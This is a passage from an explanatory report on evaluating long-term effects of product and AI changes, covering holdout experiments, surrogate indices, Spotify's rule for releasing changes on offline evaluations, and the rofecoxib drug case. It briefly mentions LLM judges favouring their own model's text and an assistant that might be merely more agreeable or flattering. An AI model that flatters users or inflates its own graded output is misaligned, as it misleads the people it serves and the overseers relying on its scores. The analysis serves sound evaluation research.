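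People who keep the same cookie for months may be unusual, and the learned effects could be an artifact of studying them. Hohnhold and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because ad quality reliably predicted the effects. Their model for predicting learning is less certain because they had very little data. Each study took about three months and provided only one data point.

### Pandora's 21 months of advertisements

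Three months may still be too short. From June 2014 to April 2016, the internet radio service Pandora randomly assigned listeners to nine groups with different amounts of advertising and kept everyone in the same group throughout. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses the results for almost 35 million people. The groups differed in how often ads interrupted the music and how many ads played in each break. Pandora could not always sell every slot, so the average number of ads actually heard ranged from 2.7 to 5.0 an hour across the groups.

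In the final month, each additional ad per hour reduced listening by 2.1%, plus or minus about 0.2 percentage points. About four fifths of the decline came from people listening on fewer days or not at all, and the rest from shorter listening on the days they used Pandora.

This effect took 12 to 15 months to settle. A 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02% at first and by 0.07% by the end. Goli and colleagues conclude that a test of a month or two could have underestimated the long-run effect threefold. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a second Pandora experiment, on more than seven million users over 18 months, in which listening again took more than a year to stabilise, while sales of the ad-free subscription stabilised in less than six months.

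A short test would still have correctly shown that more ads reduce listening, and it might have led to the same decision. One more ad per hour was an increase of about 28%. If listening falls by 2%, the total number of ads played still rises by about 25%, ignoring people who switch to the subscription. An error in estimating the size of an effect matters most when the gains and losses are nearly equal.

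### When early results pointed the wrong way

Facebook ranks posts partly by how likely people are to click, like or comment, and partly by quality scores that demote material such as clickbait. It removed some of the quality scores for a random group of users, known inside the company as the minimal integrity holdout. After one month, these users were more active than other users on most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active.

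The evidence for this reversal is weaker than the evidence for Pandora's results. Cunningham and colleagues take the one-month figures from an internal Facebook document and the two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. They do not say how large the later decline was.

YouTube found a similar pattern when it lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a holdout group.

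Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, describe two more cases. Facebook sent some people only the notifications most relevant to them. They spent less time on Facebook at first, but after a year they were spending more time there than the control group. Microsoft deliberately gave some Bing users worse search results. These users put more effort into rewording their searches, which could be mistaken for greater engagement, but they gradually lost confidence in Bing and returned less often.

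These four cases probably have a common cause. People respond to a headline or a notification in seconds, but they change their opinion of the service only after seeing many of them. Clickbait can therefore get a click each time while slowly making people less inclined to come back.

### How often effects reverse

*Evaluating for the Long Term* came out of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of them did not think reversals between the short and long run were a common problem. They also thought that published accounts exaggerate the problem, because a reversal is more interesting than a result that held up.

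The participants named three areas where reversals are more likely. The first is changes to the quality or relevance of content, as at Facebook, YouTube and Bing. The second is aggressive charging in games, which raises revenue until players leave. The third is pricing at companies such as Airbnb, where a new price may affect last-minute bookings differently from early ones, and a short test can include an unrepresentative mix of the two.

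The effects of most ordinary changes seem more predictable. For example, several platforms have kept some users on a feed that shows posts mostly by date instead of predicted interest. In one Facebook test, these users spent 3% less time on the site after ten days, and time spent was still falling when the test ended. In another Facebook test, which lasted three months, time spent fell by 20% on average. Twitter users who had been on such a feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. The tests differed in their details, but a short one would have shown the right direction of the effect.

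The best systematic evidence comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reviews past tests of the company's recommendation algorithms, which included 1,098 test groups. A prediction from the first two weeks of data would have led to the same conclusion as 63 days of data about 95% of the time. It would never have led Netflix to release a version that was significantly worse in the 63-day data.

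The 95% is less impressive given that someone who predicted "no clear effect" every time would have been right about 79% of the time, because that share of the 63-day results was not statistically significant. Of the versions that looked significantly better after two weeks, 79% also did so after 63 days. But the two-week prediction identified only 65% of the versions that were significantly better after 63 days. Zhang and colleagues argue that a company could make up for the missed improvements by running about 53% more tests, which shorter tests would allow.

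The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. About 86.5% of the two-week predictions were not significant, 7.5 points more than the share of 63-day results that were not significant, so the two could have agreed at most 92.5% of the time. That is still high, but some agreement was inevitable because the 63-day outcome was an average that included the first 14 days. Also, 63 days is too short to detect a reversal like the one in Facebook's two-year holdout.

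Microsoft's researchers also looked for reversals in their own tests. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues wrote in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2012), as quoted by Sigerson and colleagues, that they "could not find a single experiment" in which a significant effect in one direction became significant in the other. This strict definition excludes a benefit that fades to nothing or turns into a harm too small to be significant.

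### Effects that fade and effects that grow

Effects change in size much more often than they change direction. A novelty effect occurs when people respond to something because it is new and then lose interest. When Pinterest introduced badges, small marks that tell users something is waiting for them, daily users rose by 7%, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. The warm chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial similarly lost most of their lead in engagement within a month. One platform at the workshop ignores the first few days of every test for this reason, though some participants doubted that novelty effects would usually change a decision.

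Effects on how often people return tend to change most after a test ends. On social media, according to the workshop participants, a change in ranking takes around a month to reach half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final size along an exponential curve, as the learning about ads did at Google, the share visible after t days is:

share of final effect = 1 − 2^(−t/30)

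A one-week test would then show about 15% of the final effect, a two-week test 28% and a three-month test 88%. A short test might show no significant effect on daily return because most of the effect has not yet appeared.

### Why few long tests exist

Nobody knows exactly how rare reversals are, because companies run few tests long enough to find them. According to Sigerson and colleagues, platforms with more than ten million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, and most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less. They found at least seven platforms that have run some tests of a single feature for three months or longer.

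A long test requires engineers to maintain two versions of the product and the company to withhold what it believes is an improvement from some users. The long tests that exist are also unrepresentative. Teams usually end a test early if the result is very good or very bad, so those that continue tend to have moderate effects. Companies also tend to reserve dedicated long-term holdouts for their most important changes.

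The experts' view that reversals are rare deserves considerable weight, since they have seen many results that their companies never published. But they could only have noticed a reversal in a test that ran long enough to show one. Rare mistakes also add up, since a platform that runs 10,000 tests a year would misjudge 100 changes if 1% of those tests pointed the wrong way.

### More activity does not mean better lives

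All this evidence concerns whether early activity predicts later activity or revenue, and neither is the same as users' welfare. The decline in Facebook's minimal integrity holdout suggests that clickbait was bad for Facebook's business in the long run, but it is only indirect evidence that clickbait harmed readers. A feature that makes people lonelier and more dependent could raise daily return in the first week and keep it high for years, and the workshop's experts would not count that as a reversal.

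Measuring welfare in a holdout is possible but difficult. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes rarely affect satisfaction or wellbeing enough for a typical experiment to detect, but they can change how often people report specific experiences such as harassment.

Researchers tried to measure what Facebook was worth to people in one of its holdouts. Since 2013, the company has shown almost no ads to a random group of users, recently 0.5% of them, from the day they join. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, surveyed 53,166 people in 13 countries, some from this group and some who saw ads as usual. They asked each person whether they would give up Facebook for a month for a set sum, between $5 and $100 in the United States. A few people, chosen at random, actually received the offer, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly.

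People who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than people who didn't, but valued it about as much. The typical person who saw ads wanted $31.04 to give it up, compared with $31.95 for the typical person who didn't. The confidence interval for the difference runs from $3.06 less to $1.25 more. Researchers using time spent as a surrogate for value would have concluded that ads made Facebook noticeably worse for users.

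The survey has limits as a measure of welfare. It reached only people who still used Facebook, so it missed anyone the ads had driven away. People may also demand a lot of money to give up a habit that does them no good. Five of the seven researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner.

### Predicting the long run from several measures

Companies can't wait a year before every decision, so some try to predict the long-run effect. In 2019 the economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed a surrogate index, which turns several short-term measures into one prediction of the long-term outcome. The company starts with past users whose outcome it already knows. Write S for everything it measured about a user in the first two weeks and Y for the long-term outcome:

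index(s) = average of Y among past users with S = s

It then calculates the index for everyone in a new A/B test and compares the two groups:

predicted long-run effect = average index with the change − average index without it

The two-week predictions at Netflix came from a simple index of this kind. It used only a user's activity on each of the first 14 days:

index = b₀ + b₁ × activity on day 1 + … + b₁₄ × activity on day 14

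The method depends on two assumptions. Surrogacy is Prentice's condition applied to a set of measures instead of one: people with the same early behaviour must have the same long-term outcomes on average, whether or not they got the change. Comparability means that early behaviour predicts the outcome in the new test just as it did among past users:

P(Y | S) among past users = P(Y | S) in the new test

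A permanent change to a product usually violates surrogacy, because it keeps affecting people after the measurements stop. Suppose two people use a chatbot equally often for two weeks, but one has a more flattering version. Six more months of flattery could affect that person in ways the early usage records do not predict. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, found signs that both assumptions failed in data from 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash.

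### Why a simple surrogate is hard to beat

The simplest alternative is to predict a long-run metric from its short-run version, such as using visits this week to predict visits in six months. Sigerson and colleagues report that more complex indices often do no better. One reason is that early visits may be part of the long-run total. Another is that the workshop participants mostly judged a surrogate by whether it led to the same decision as the long-run metric, which is easier than predicting the size of an effect. Managers can also understand why visits rose, but they lose trust in a complicated index when nobody can explain why it changed.

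The simple version works less well for rare events such as travel bookings, for new products, and for revenue that comes at the expense of engagement. It doesn't exist for some metrics, such as the number of people who use a service at least once a month, which a one-week test can't measure.

Companies that do build an index can learn it from ordinary usage records or from past experiments. Usage records are plentiful but can mislead because of confounding. An example from Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individual Treatment Regimes*, shows how badly. Suppose that half of an app's users have plenty of free time (F = 1) and the others don't (F = 0), and that a random half of each get a new feature (Z = 1):

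early use = Z + 10 × F + noise

later use = −Z + 10 × F + noise

The feature raises early use by one unit and lowers later use by one unit. Yet if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between early and later use is 0.94, because people with free time use the app heavily in both periods. This is a case of the surrogate paradox. An index fitted to these records without data on free time would predict that the feature increases later use.

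In the Pandora experiment, more ads led to more paid subscriptions. When Goli and colleagues analysed the same data without using the random assignment, more ads seemed to lead to fewer subscriptions.

For this reason, the workshop participants preferred to learn from past experiments, each of which provides one early effect and one late effect, like the trials in the colon cancer research. Hartog and colleagues predict a new experiment's effect on day 55 from its effects during the first 20 days, using the past experiments that most resemble it. On DoorDash's data, this worked better than the alternatives they tried. Netflix has also built a metric from past experiments. According to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), researchers checked the metric on 123 tests, and Netflix then adopted it and has calculated it for 257 tests.

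If the group given a new feature happens to contain unusually active people, its early and late results will both look good, and the two effects will seem related even if the feature did nothing. Researchers can avoid this by splitting each experiment's users at random, then measuring the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other.

An index also works only for changes like those used to build it, and teams can game it. If a team knows that people who return on day 7 tend to stay for months, it can send everyone a notification that day. More people will return on day 7, but they may be no more likely to stay.

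The main obstacle is the shortage of long experiments. Building an index with ten components takes at least ten long experiments, and preferably many more. Checking an existing index takes fewer, and the workshop participants thought even a handful were often worth running. Some of these could be audit experiments, which test changes that the company would otherwise release based on the surrogate alone.

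### Why holdouts are harder for chatbots

Chatbots change so often that it can be unclear what a holdout measures. Suppose OpenAI had kept a random group on the January 2025 version of ChatGPT for a year. Everyone else would have used GG, then HH for a few days, then GG again, and then GPT-5. If the groups differed in loneliness at the end of the year, nobody could tell which version caused the difference. Sigerson and colleagues list treatments that change during a test as one of the field's unsolved problems.

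Keeping an old model running also takes computing power and staff, and it may deprive people of safety improvements. OpenAI could hardly have justified leaving people on HH for a year to study the effects. A company could more practically adapt Google's method by giving a new model to a random half of users three months before the rest. After that, everyone would have the same model, and any difference between the halves would reflect the extra three months. The company could then retire the old model, though it would miss any harm that takes more than three months of extra use to develop.

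Users also switch between chatbots. *State of AI* (2026), a study of a service that gives access to many companies' models, describes users who left DeepSeek's models, tried others and came back. YipitData, a market research company, followed Americans who were paying for ChatGPT in December 2025. Six months later, 72.5% of those who had also been paying for Claude were still paying for ChatGPT, compared with 80.4% of the others.

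A holdout is harder to interpret when people can switch to a competitor. If someone dislikes the old model and opens another company's app, the first company will know only that they left. Their wellbeing a year later will depend partly on the other chatbot. If more people leave one group than the other, comparing those who remain is no longer fair. The company could survey everyone it originally assigned, including those who left, but *Long-term Measurements* (2026) warns that people drop out of long studies and may behave differently when they know researchers are watching.

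Holdouts are easier for AI systems that do a narrower job. *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (2026) describes a delivery app with millions of users, where AI agents put together and send personalised marketing messages. A persistent holdout group gets the company's usual messages. The main outcome is the number of days people use the app, so even this holdout measures activity and not whether the messages benefit recipients.

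*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a three-week test of a conversational assistant with about 6,700 users in each group. The new version increased the share of users who returned on day 7 by 2.6 percentage points. Users also expressed appreciation more often and disagreed less, but they did not spend more time with the assistant, and there was no statistically significant increase in how often they gained insights. These results would fit either a more helpful assistant or a merely more agreeable one, and return visits can't distinguish between the two.

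## A proposed rule for releasing changes on offline tests alone

Two weeks is too short to detect most delayed harms, but it is a long time for a team with dozens of new prompts to try. Each test of user engagement with Meta's AI assistant takes seven days. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) says a typical experiment can settle only a handful of the comparisons teams would like to make. Most A/B tests also end without a release. At Spotify, only about 12% lead to a released improvement, according to the company's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals*.

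In an offline test, which is faster than an A/B test, developers run the old and new versions on the same prepared tasks, without users, and often have another AI model, called a judge, grade the answers. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) of Spotify asks when a good offline result is enough to release a change without an A/B test. Schultzberg treats each past product change as a trial and checks whether its effect on the offline test predicted its effect on users. This is trial-level surrogacy, the standard that cancer researchers applied to disease-free survival. If the offline test meets this standard, a company can use a simple rule to decide whether to release a new change, reject it or send it to an A/B test.

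### Why agreement with human raters is not enough

Developers usually check an AI judge by having people grade the same answers. High agreement means the judge can stand in for the human graders, but it doesn't mean users benefit when the grades improve. Users may not care about the quality the judge grades, or may not notice a small improvement.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes agreement with human raters as necessary but not sufficient. The developers had an AI explain why a service was recommending a film or show, and checked the explanations with an LLM judge that agreed well with human raters. They then ran a five-week A/B test on tens of millions of people to see whether the explanations helped. Sessions in which people found something to play rose by 0.3%.

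Another common check is whether a benchmark ranks whole models in the same order as human preferences do. The models may differ enormously in ability, so a benchmark can pass this check and still fail to distinguish a slightly better prompt from a slightly worse one.

Prentice's condition, the standard for unit-level surrogacy, can't be used to answer the question either, because it compares the outcomes of people with the same surrogate value and an offline test involves no people. Schultzberg also uses two invented examples to prove that unit-level and trial-level surrogacy can each hold without the other.

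In the first, a score carries the whole effect of every change, but a higher score helps users after some changes and hurts them after others. Suppose that these four kinds of change are equally common:

| Effect on the score | What each point of score is worth to users | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +2 | +½ | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +2 | −½ | −1 |

Within each test, users with the same score have the same expected outcome whichever version they had, so Prentice's condition holds. But a change that raises the score by two points is as likely to hurt users as a change that raises it by one point, so the score doesn't help decide what to release.

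In the second example, every change raises the average score and the average outcome by the same amount, but each user's score and outcome also vary randomly and independently. Among users with the same score, those with the new version still do better, so Prentice's condition fails. But a manager who knew a change's average effect on the score would know exactly its average effect on the outcome.

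### A good test can look bad in noisy records

Schultzberg illustrates the rule with an invented AI support agent. In offline tests, a judge decides whether each reply resolves the customer's problem correctly under company policy. The outcome for users is the resolution rate, the share of problems that the agent resolves without handing them over to a human or hearing from the customer again within seven days. The company has records of 200 past changes, with effects in percentage points.

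| | Offline score | Resolution rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of a past change | +0.5 | +0.05 |
| Variance of the true effects | 4 | 0.09 |
| Variance of the measurement error | 1 | 0.09 |

The trial-level R² between the true effects is 0.6, but the company sees only estimates. Each offline test uses a limited number of tasks, and each A/B test a limited number of customers. Four fifths of the variance in the offline results is real and the rest is error. In the A/B results, only half is real. The R² in the records is therefore much lower:

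0.6 × 4/(4 + 1) × 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.24

A company that relied on this figure might abandon a useful offline test. To correct it, the company can estimate the error variances for each test and subtract them from the variances in the records. The covariance needs no correction as long as the errors in the two tests are unrelated. In simulations with 200 changes, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation, the uncorrected estimate averaged 0.13 and the corrected one 0.53. The corrected estimate was still typically off by about 0.17 in any one set of records.

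The correction can also make a test look better than it is. If the judge scores the same conversations that the company uses to measure the outcome, an unusually easy batch of customers will improve both results. When the errors had a correlation of 0.5 in Schultzberg's simulations, a true R² of 0.6 came out as 0.98.

### How the rule sets its thresholds

The company first chooses the largest risk it will accept that a released change does not help users. Schultzberg uses 10% for the support agent. The company releases a change if its offline gain is at least:

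threshold = m_S + (z × √v − m_Y) × A/C

Past changes had average effects of m_S = 0.5 on the offline score and m_Y = 0.05 on users. The variance of the offline results, including error, is A = 5. The covariance between the offline effects and the effects on users is C ≈ 0.465. The variance in user effects that the offline result leaves unexplained is v = 0.09 − C²/A ≈ 0.047. The value of z depends on the accepted risk and is 1.28 for a 10% risk.

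To keep the risk to 10%, the predicted gain in the resolution rate must be at least z × √v, or 0.277 points. A typical change brings 0.05 points, so the other 0.227 must come from a better-than-average offline result. Raising the predicted gain by one point requires A/C, or about 10.8, more points of offline score. The change must therefore beat the average offline gain by 2.44 points, which puts the threshold at 2.94. Replacing z with −z gives the rejection threshold, −3.02, below which the chance that the change would have helped is at most 10%.

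Only 14% of changes score high enough for release and 6% low enough for rejection, so the other 80% still need an A/B test. The 10% limit applies to a change exactly at the threshold, and most released changes score higher, so only about 5% of all releases fail to help. Released changes raise the resolution rate by 0.38 points on average.

The savings depend heavily on how well the offline test predicts user effects.

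| True R² | Release above | Released | Rejected | Sent to an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 | 3% | 0.4% | 97% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 | 14% | 6% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 | 27% | 16% | 57% |

Even with an R² of 0.9, higher than the 0.85 for disease-free survival in colon cancer, a company would still run more than half of its A/B tests. The company can also lower the threshold by making the offline test more precise. Halving the offline error reduces the threshold from 2.94 to 2.36, and doubling the error raises it to 5.18.

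The rule limits how often a release fails to help, but not how much harm a bad release does. It counts lowering the resolution rate by a hundredth of a point as the same mistake as lowering it by a whole point. Like an ordinary A/B test, it can also miss serious harm to a few customers.

### A judge that misreads the new version

Adding tasks to an offline test reduces random error but doesn't correct a judge's bias. Suppose the old support agent gives a good reply to 63% of customers and the new one to 65%, a real gain of 2.0 points. The judge approves 90% of the old agent's good replies and 5% of its bad ones.

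If the judge is equally accurate on both versions, it reports a gain of 1.7 points. This error is harmless as long as it shrinks the results of every change by the same 15%, because the company's records will contain the same shrinkage. But suppose the new agent writes in an unfamiliar style, and the judge approves only 87% of its good replies:

old version: 63% × 0.90 + 37% × 0.05 = 58.55%

new version: 65% × 0.87 + 35% × 0.05 = 58.30%

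The real gain of 2.0 points now looks like a loss of 0.25. If the company knows only that the judge's accuracy differs by at most three points between versions, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 3.2. The bias can also favour the new version, since language models tend to score their own text higher. A company that switches its agent to the model it uses as a judge could see the score rise for that reason alone.

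To detect the problem, the company needs people to grade replies from both versions so that it can compare the judge's accuracy on each. A single accuracy figure won't reveal it. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges at the digital bank Nubank agreed with the majority of three human analysts between 73% and 89% of the time, even after the researchers had optimised the judges' instructions. At that level of agreement, a judge's accuracy could easily differ by three points between versions.

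### How using the rule hides its failures

Once a company adopts the rule, it stops measuring how the changes that the rule releases or rejects affect users. In the support example, it runs A/B tests only on changes that score between −3.02 and 2.94. Large offline gains could then stop helping customers, as Goodhart's law warns, perhaps because developers have learned what raises the judge's scores. The company may not notice, because it no longer runs A/B tests on changes with such large gains.

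Schultzberg's remedy is the audit experiment, in which the company randomly picks some of the changes it would otherwise release on offline evidence alone and tests them on users as well. Because the choice is random, the audited changes represent all the releases. In the support example, they should raise the resolution rate by 0.38 points on average. If the increase falls short by more than chance would explain, the rule no longer works.

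In one simulation, a break occurs partway through, after which true offline gains beyond two points reduce the benefit to users. Without audits, 31% of releases after the break fail to help, about three times the promised limit. A statistical alarm based only on the remaining A/B tests detects the problem in 1.7% of runs. With audits of 40% of releases, the same kind of alarm detects it in 96% of runs, typically after three or four rounds of changes, and the company goes back to testing everything. The number of releases that fail to help after the break falls from 59 per run to 23.

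Audits reduce the savings, though not by much. If a company audits 40% of its releases and none of its rejections, it avoids A/B tests on 14% of changes instead of 20%. It can release the audited changes to most users without delay and keep a small group on the old version.

### The test on 183 headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on real data from the Upworthy Research Archive, a record of experiments in which a website showed readers different headlines for the same article. The analysis used 183 of these experiments, with one changed headline from each. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get. The outcome was how often readers clicked.

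The corrected R² was 0.023, so a headline's gain in clarity barely predicted its gain in clicks. Noise was not the main reason, since 93% of the variance in the ratings and 74% of the variance in the click results was real. To meet the 10% limit, a headline would have needed a clarity gain of 134 points on a 0-to-100 scale. The rule therefore released nothing and sent every headline to an A/B test.

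This is the right decision, but it is an easy case. Headlines often attract clicks by withholding information, so there was little reason to expect clarity to predict clicks. The data show that the rule can detect a useless offline test, but because the rule released nothing, they do not show that its releases are safe when the offline test is useful. Schultzberg's evidence for that comes from simulations.

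### Finding enough comparable changes

An A/B test measures the effect of a change directly, but the rule works only if the next change resembles past ones. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), which Schultzberg co-wrote, draws the same contrast for experiments that use AI-generated responses instead of human ones. Such experiments are "correct only by assumption", and the assumptions are hardest to justify where AI could help most.

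Mixing different kinds of change can make a useless offline test look predictive. Suppose that new prompts tend to do badly both offline and with users, while new models tend to do well on both. Offline scores may then appear to predict user effects across the whole set, even if they can't distinguish good prompts from bad ones or good models from bad ones. In one of Schultzberg's examples, R² is zero within each of two kinds of change but 0.81 when they are combined. A company should therefore define its kinds of change before looking at the results, and analyse each kind separately.

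Li and colleagues used a model to predict, from the answers of Meta's assistant, how likely users were to return within six hours, and compared its scores with later A/B results. In 113 comparisons from eight experiments, the raw score gave a confident prediction in the wrong direction 31 times. All 31 errors came from comparisons between models in different capability tiers. An adjusted score, which took into account the tier and other information available before the test, never gave a confident prediction in the wrong direction. Li and colleagues fixed the adjustment before the experiments began but chose to split the results by tier afterwards.

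The adjustment made no clear difference when both versions came from the same tier. Of the adjusted score's 42 confident predictions about such pairs, the A/B tests confirmed 25 and found no significant effect in the other 17. Developers make same-tier comparisons most often, when they choose between prompts or between versions of a model in training. The results are good enough to help a team decide what to test first, which is the only use Li and colleagues recommend.

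The formula assumes that the true effects follow a normal distribution. In simulations, it still works well when they are moderately skewed or have more extreme values, but it fails when one change in five follows a weaker relationship without the company noticing. The estimated R² is then nearly right, but 26% of releases fail to help, although the company set the limit at 10%.

Small archives are another problem. In simulations with a 5% limit on the failure rate, about one in five archives of 100 changes led to a rule that exceeded the limit. With 400 changes, about one in seventeen did. The average failure rate was well below 5% in both cases, but a company has only one archive and can't tell whether the resulting rule exceeds the limit. Few teams have hundreds of comparable changes with both kinds of result. Upworthy's archive contains more than 32,000 experiments, but Schultzberg started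 with 4,873 of them and had only 183 left after exclusions.

Many companies also A/B test only the changes that did well offline. Spotify recommends this order, which saves time, but the resulting records are missing most of the bad offline results. Schultzberg gives an example in which such records make a true R² of 0.6 look like 1. A company can correct for this if it knows exactly which changes it screened out and why, but teams often make these decisions informally.

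### What companies have found so far

Companies have reported conflicting evidence on how well offline gains predict online ones. At Nubank, Gupta and colleagues compared ten versions of an agent that helps customers find out where their bank card is. Versions that failed fewer offline checks also earned higher customer ratings right after the conversation. The two best versions had failure rates 20 to 25 percentage points lower than the original agent's and raised a standard satisfaction score by 37 points.

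This is encouraging, but the differences were unusually large. The original agent could only look up help articles and pass customers to a human, while later versions could track a card and send a new one. Each version built on earlier ones, and the researchers had used the offline scores to drop unpromising versions. The results therefore don't show whether the offline checks could identify the better of two similar agents, which a team needs to know for most releases.

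*A/B Agent* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between an AI judge's overall score for a proposed strategy and the strategy's result in an A/B test, or an R² of about 0.45. The best single criterion, correctness, had a correlation of 0.74.

Microsoft found much weaker links for the code suggestions in GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares five offline benchmarks with the results of 20 A/B tests. None of the correlations was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Programmers tended to dismiss more suggestions from models that scored higher on a benchmark of common editing tasks, perhaps because those models made more suggestions of every kind. Higher scores on the most promising benchmark, which estimates how often programmers would accept or reject suggestions, did tend to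 go with fewer dismissals. With at most ten tests in each phase of development, Microsoft could easily have missed a real relationship.

In the Copilot tests, when Microsoft tried its final model without adapting the editor, programmers dismissed 12% more suggestions than with the existing system. When Microsoft used the same model but changed how the editor displayed suggestions, they dismissed 10% fewer, though this second result was not significant after correction. One of those changes stopped the editor from showing a suggestion again after the programmer had ignored it. An offline test that grades only the model's output would have given the same score in both cases.

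An AI's accuracy at predicting the winners of A/B tests should also be compared with the accuracy of always picking the changed web page. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) points out that published collections of A/B tests consist mainly of tests in which the changed page won, so always picking it can score 75 to 85%.

### From a week of use to lasting benefit

An A/B test usually measures another surrogate, although Schultzberg calls its result the true effect. For example, a test that counts customers as successes if they don't return within seven days will include those who gave up on the support agent. Li and colleagues warn against treating return visits as a measure of welfare or using their offline score to decide on a release.

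An offline test is therefore two steps away from lasting benefit. The rule checks only the first step, from offline to short-term effects, and nobody has measured the second, from short-term to lasting effects, for a chatbot. Suppose the R² is 0.6 for the first step and 0.5 for the second. If the offline score is related to lasting benefit only through the short-term effect, the overall R² is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. With that R², the rule in the support example would release only 3% of changes. Without that assumption, the overall relationship could be weaker. Two positive correlations guarantee a positive one overall only if their R² values add up to more than 1. Otherwise, changes with better offline scores could tend to do more lasting harm even though both correlations are positive.

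Medical researchers face a similar problem when they use AI predictions as surrogates, such as the risk of heart failure predicted from an electrocardiogram. A drug may change the risk in a way that the electrocardiogram doesn't show. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) therefore suggests measuring the real outcome in a small number of patients and using the results to correct the bias.

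Companies could collect similar data by keeping the groups in their audit experiments apart for several months and then surveying both. At first a company would have far too few audits to estimate the second link, but after auditing its releases for years, it could begin to check that link.

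## Watching for harm after release: rofecoxib and the monitoring of AI

Even a company that audits its releases follows a limited number of people for a limited time. Drug trials have the same limits, so regulators keep looking for harm after they approve a drug. The best-known case of harm discovered after approval is rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from May 1999 to September 2004. More than 80 million people took it before a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

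### A painkiller that spared the stomach

Older painkillers such as naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 reduces pain and inflammation, but blocking COX-1 leaves the stomach less protected. Rofecoxib blocks COX-2 but has little effect on COX-1. The FDA approved it for acute pain, osteoarthritis and period pain (Josefson, 2001, *FDA warns Merck over its promotion of rofecoxib*). About 5,000 patients had taken it in trials by then, and the FDA saw no increase in heart attacks or strokes among them.

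Doctors who examined patients' stomachs with a camera had found fewer ulcers with rofecoxib than with older drugs. These ulcers were a surrogate, because most of them never bleed or cause other serious problems. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*, by Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, reports a trial called VIGOR that measured the true outcome. The trial randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to naproxen or to rofecoxib at twice the highest approved long-term dose. Over a typical follow-up of nine months, the two drugs relieved arthritis equally well. Bleeding, symptomatic ulcers and similar events occurred in 2.1 per 100 patients a year on rofecoxib and 4.5 on naproxen, so the surrogate had correctly predicted fewer of these events on rofecoxib.

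In the VIGOR trial, 0.4% of the rofecoxib group had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen group. Bombardier and colleagues presented this as a lower rate with naproxen rather than a higher rate with rofecoxib. Naproxen makes blood less likely to clot, as aspirin does, so it might have protected the heart. Because VIGOR had no placebo group, it could not show whether naproxen was preventing heart attacks or rofecoxib was causing them.

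The published figures also left out three heart attacks among patients taking rofecoxib. Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), in *Expression of Concern*, write that at least two of the trial paper's authors knew about them more than four months before it was published. Including those three, there were 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks.

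Merck made the naproxen argument to an FDA advisory committee in February 2001. According to Worst Pills, Best Pills, the FDA's reviewer thought the argument could not be dismissed entirely but found several reasons to doubt that it was the only explanation. The FDA added VIGOR's results to the drug's label in April 2002, 22 months after receiving them. During those months it sent Merck a warning letter for misrepresenting the drug's safety when promoting it.

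### APPROVe and the 18-month claim

Merck set up APPROVe, a placebo-controlled trial, to test whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. The trial's investigators also monitored heart safety. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) describes the results for 1,287 people assigned to rofecoxib and 1,299 assigned to placebo, who were meant to take their tablets for three years. The events in the table are mostly heart attacks and strokes, with some other conditions that blood clots cause.

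| Period | Events on rofecoxib (per 100 patients a year) | Events on placebo (per 100 patients a year) | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0–18 | 22 (1.33) | 20 (1.13) | 1.18 (0.64 to 2.15) |
| Months 19–36 | 24 (1.71) | 6 (0.38) | 4.45 (1.77 to 13.32) |
| Whole trial | 46 (1.50) | 26 (0.78) | 1.92 (1.19 to 3.11) |

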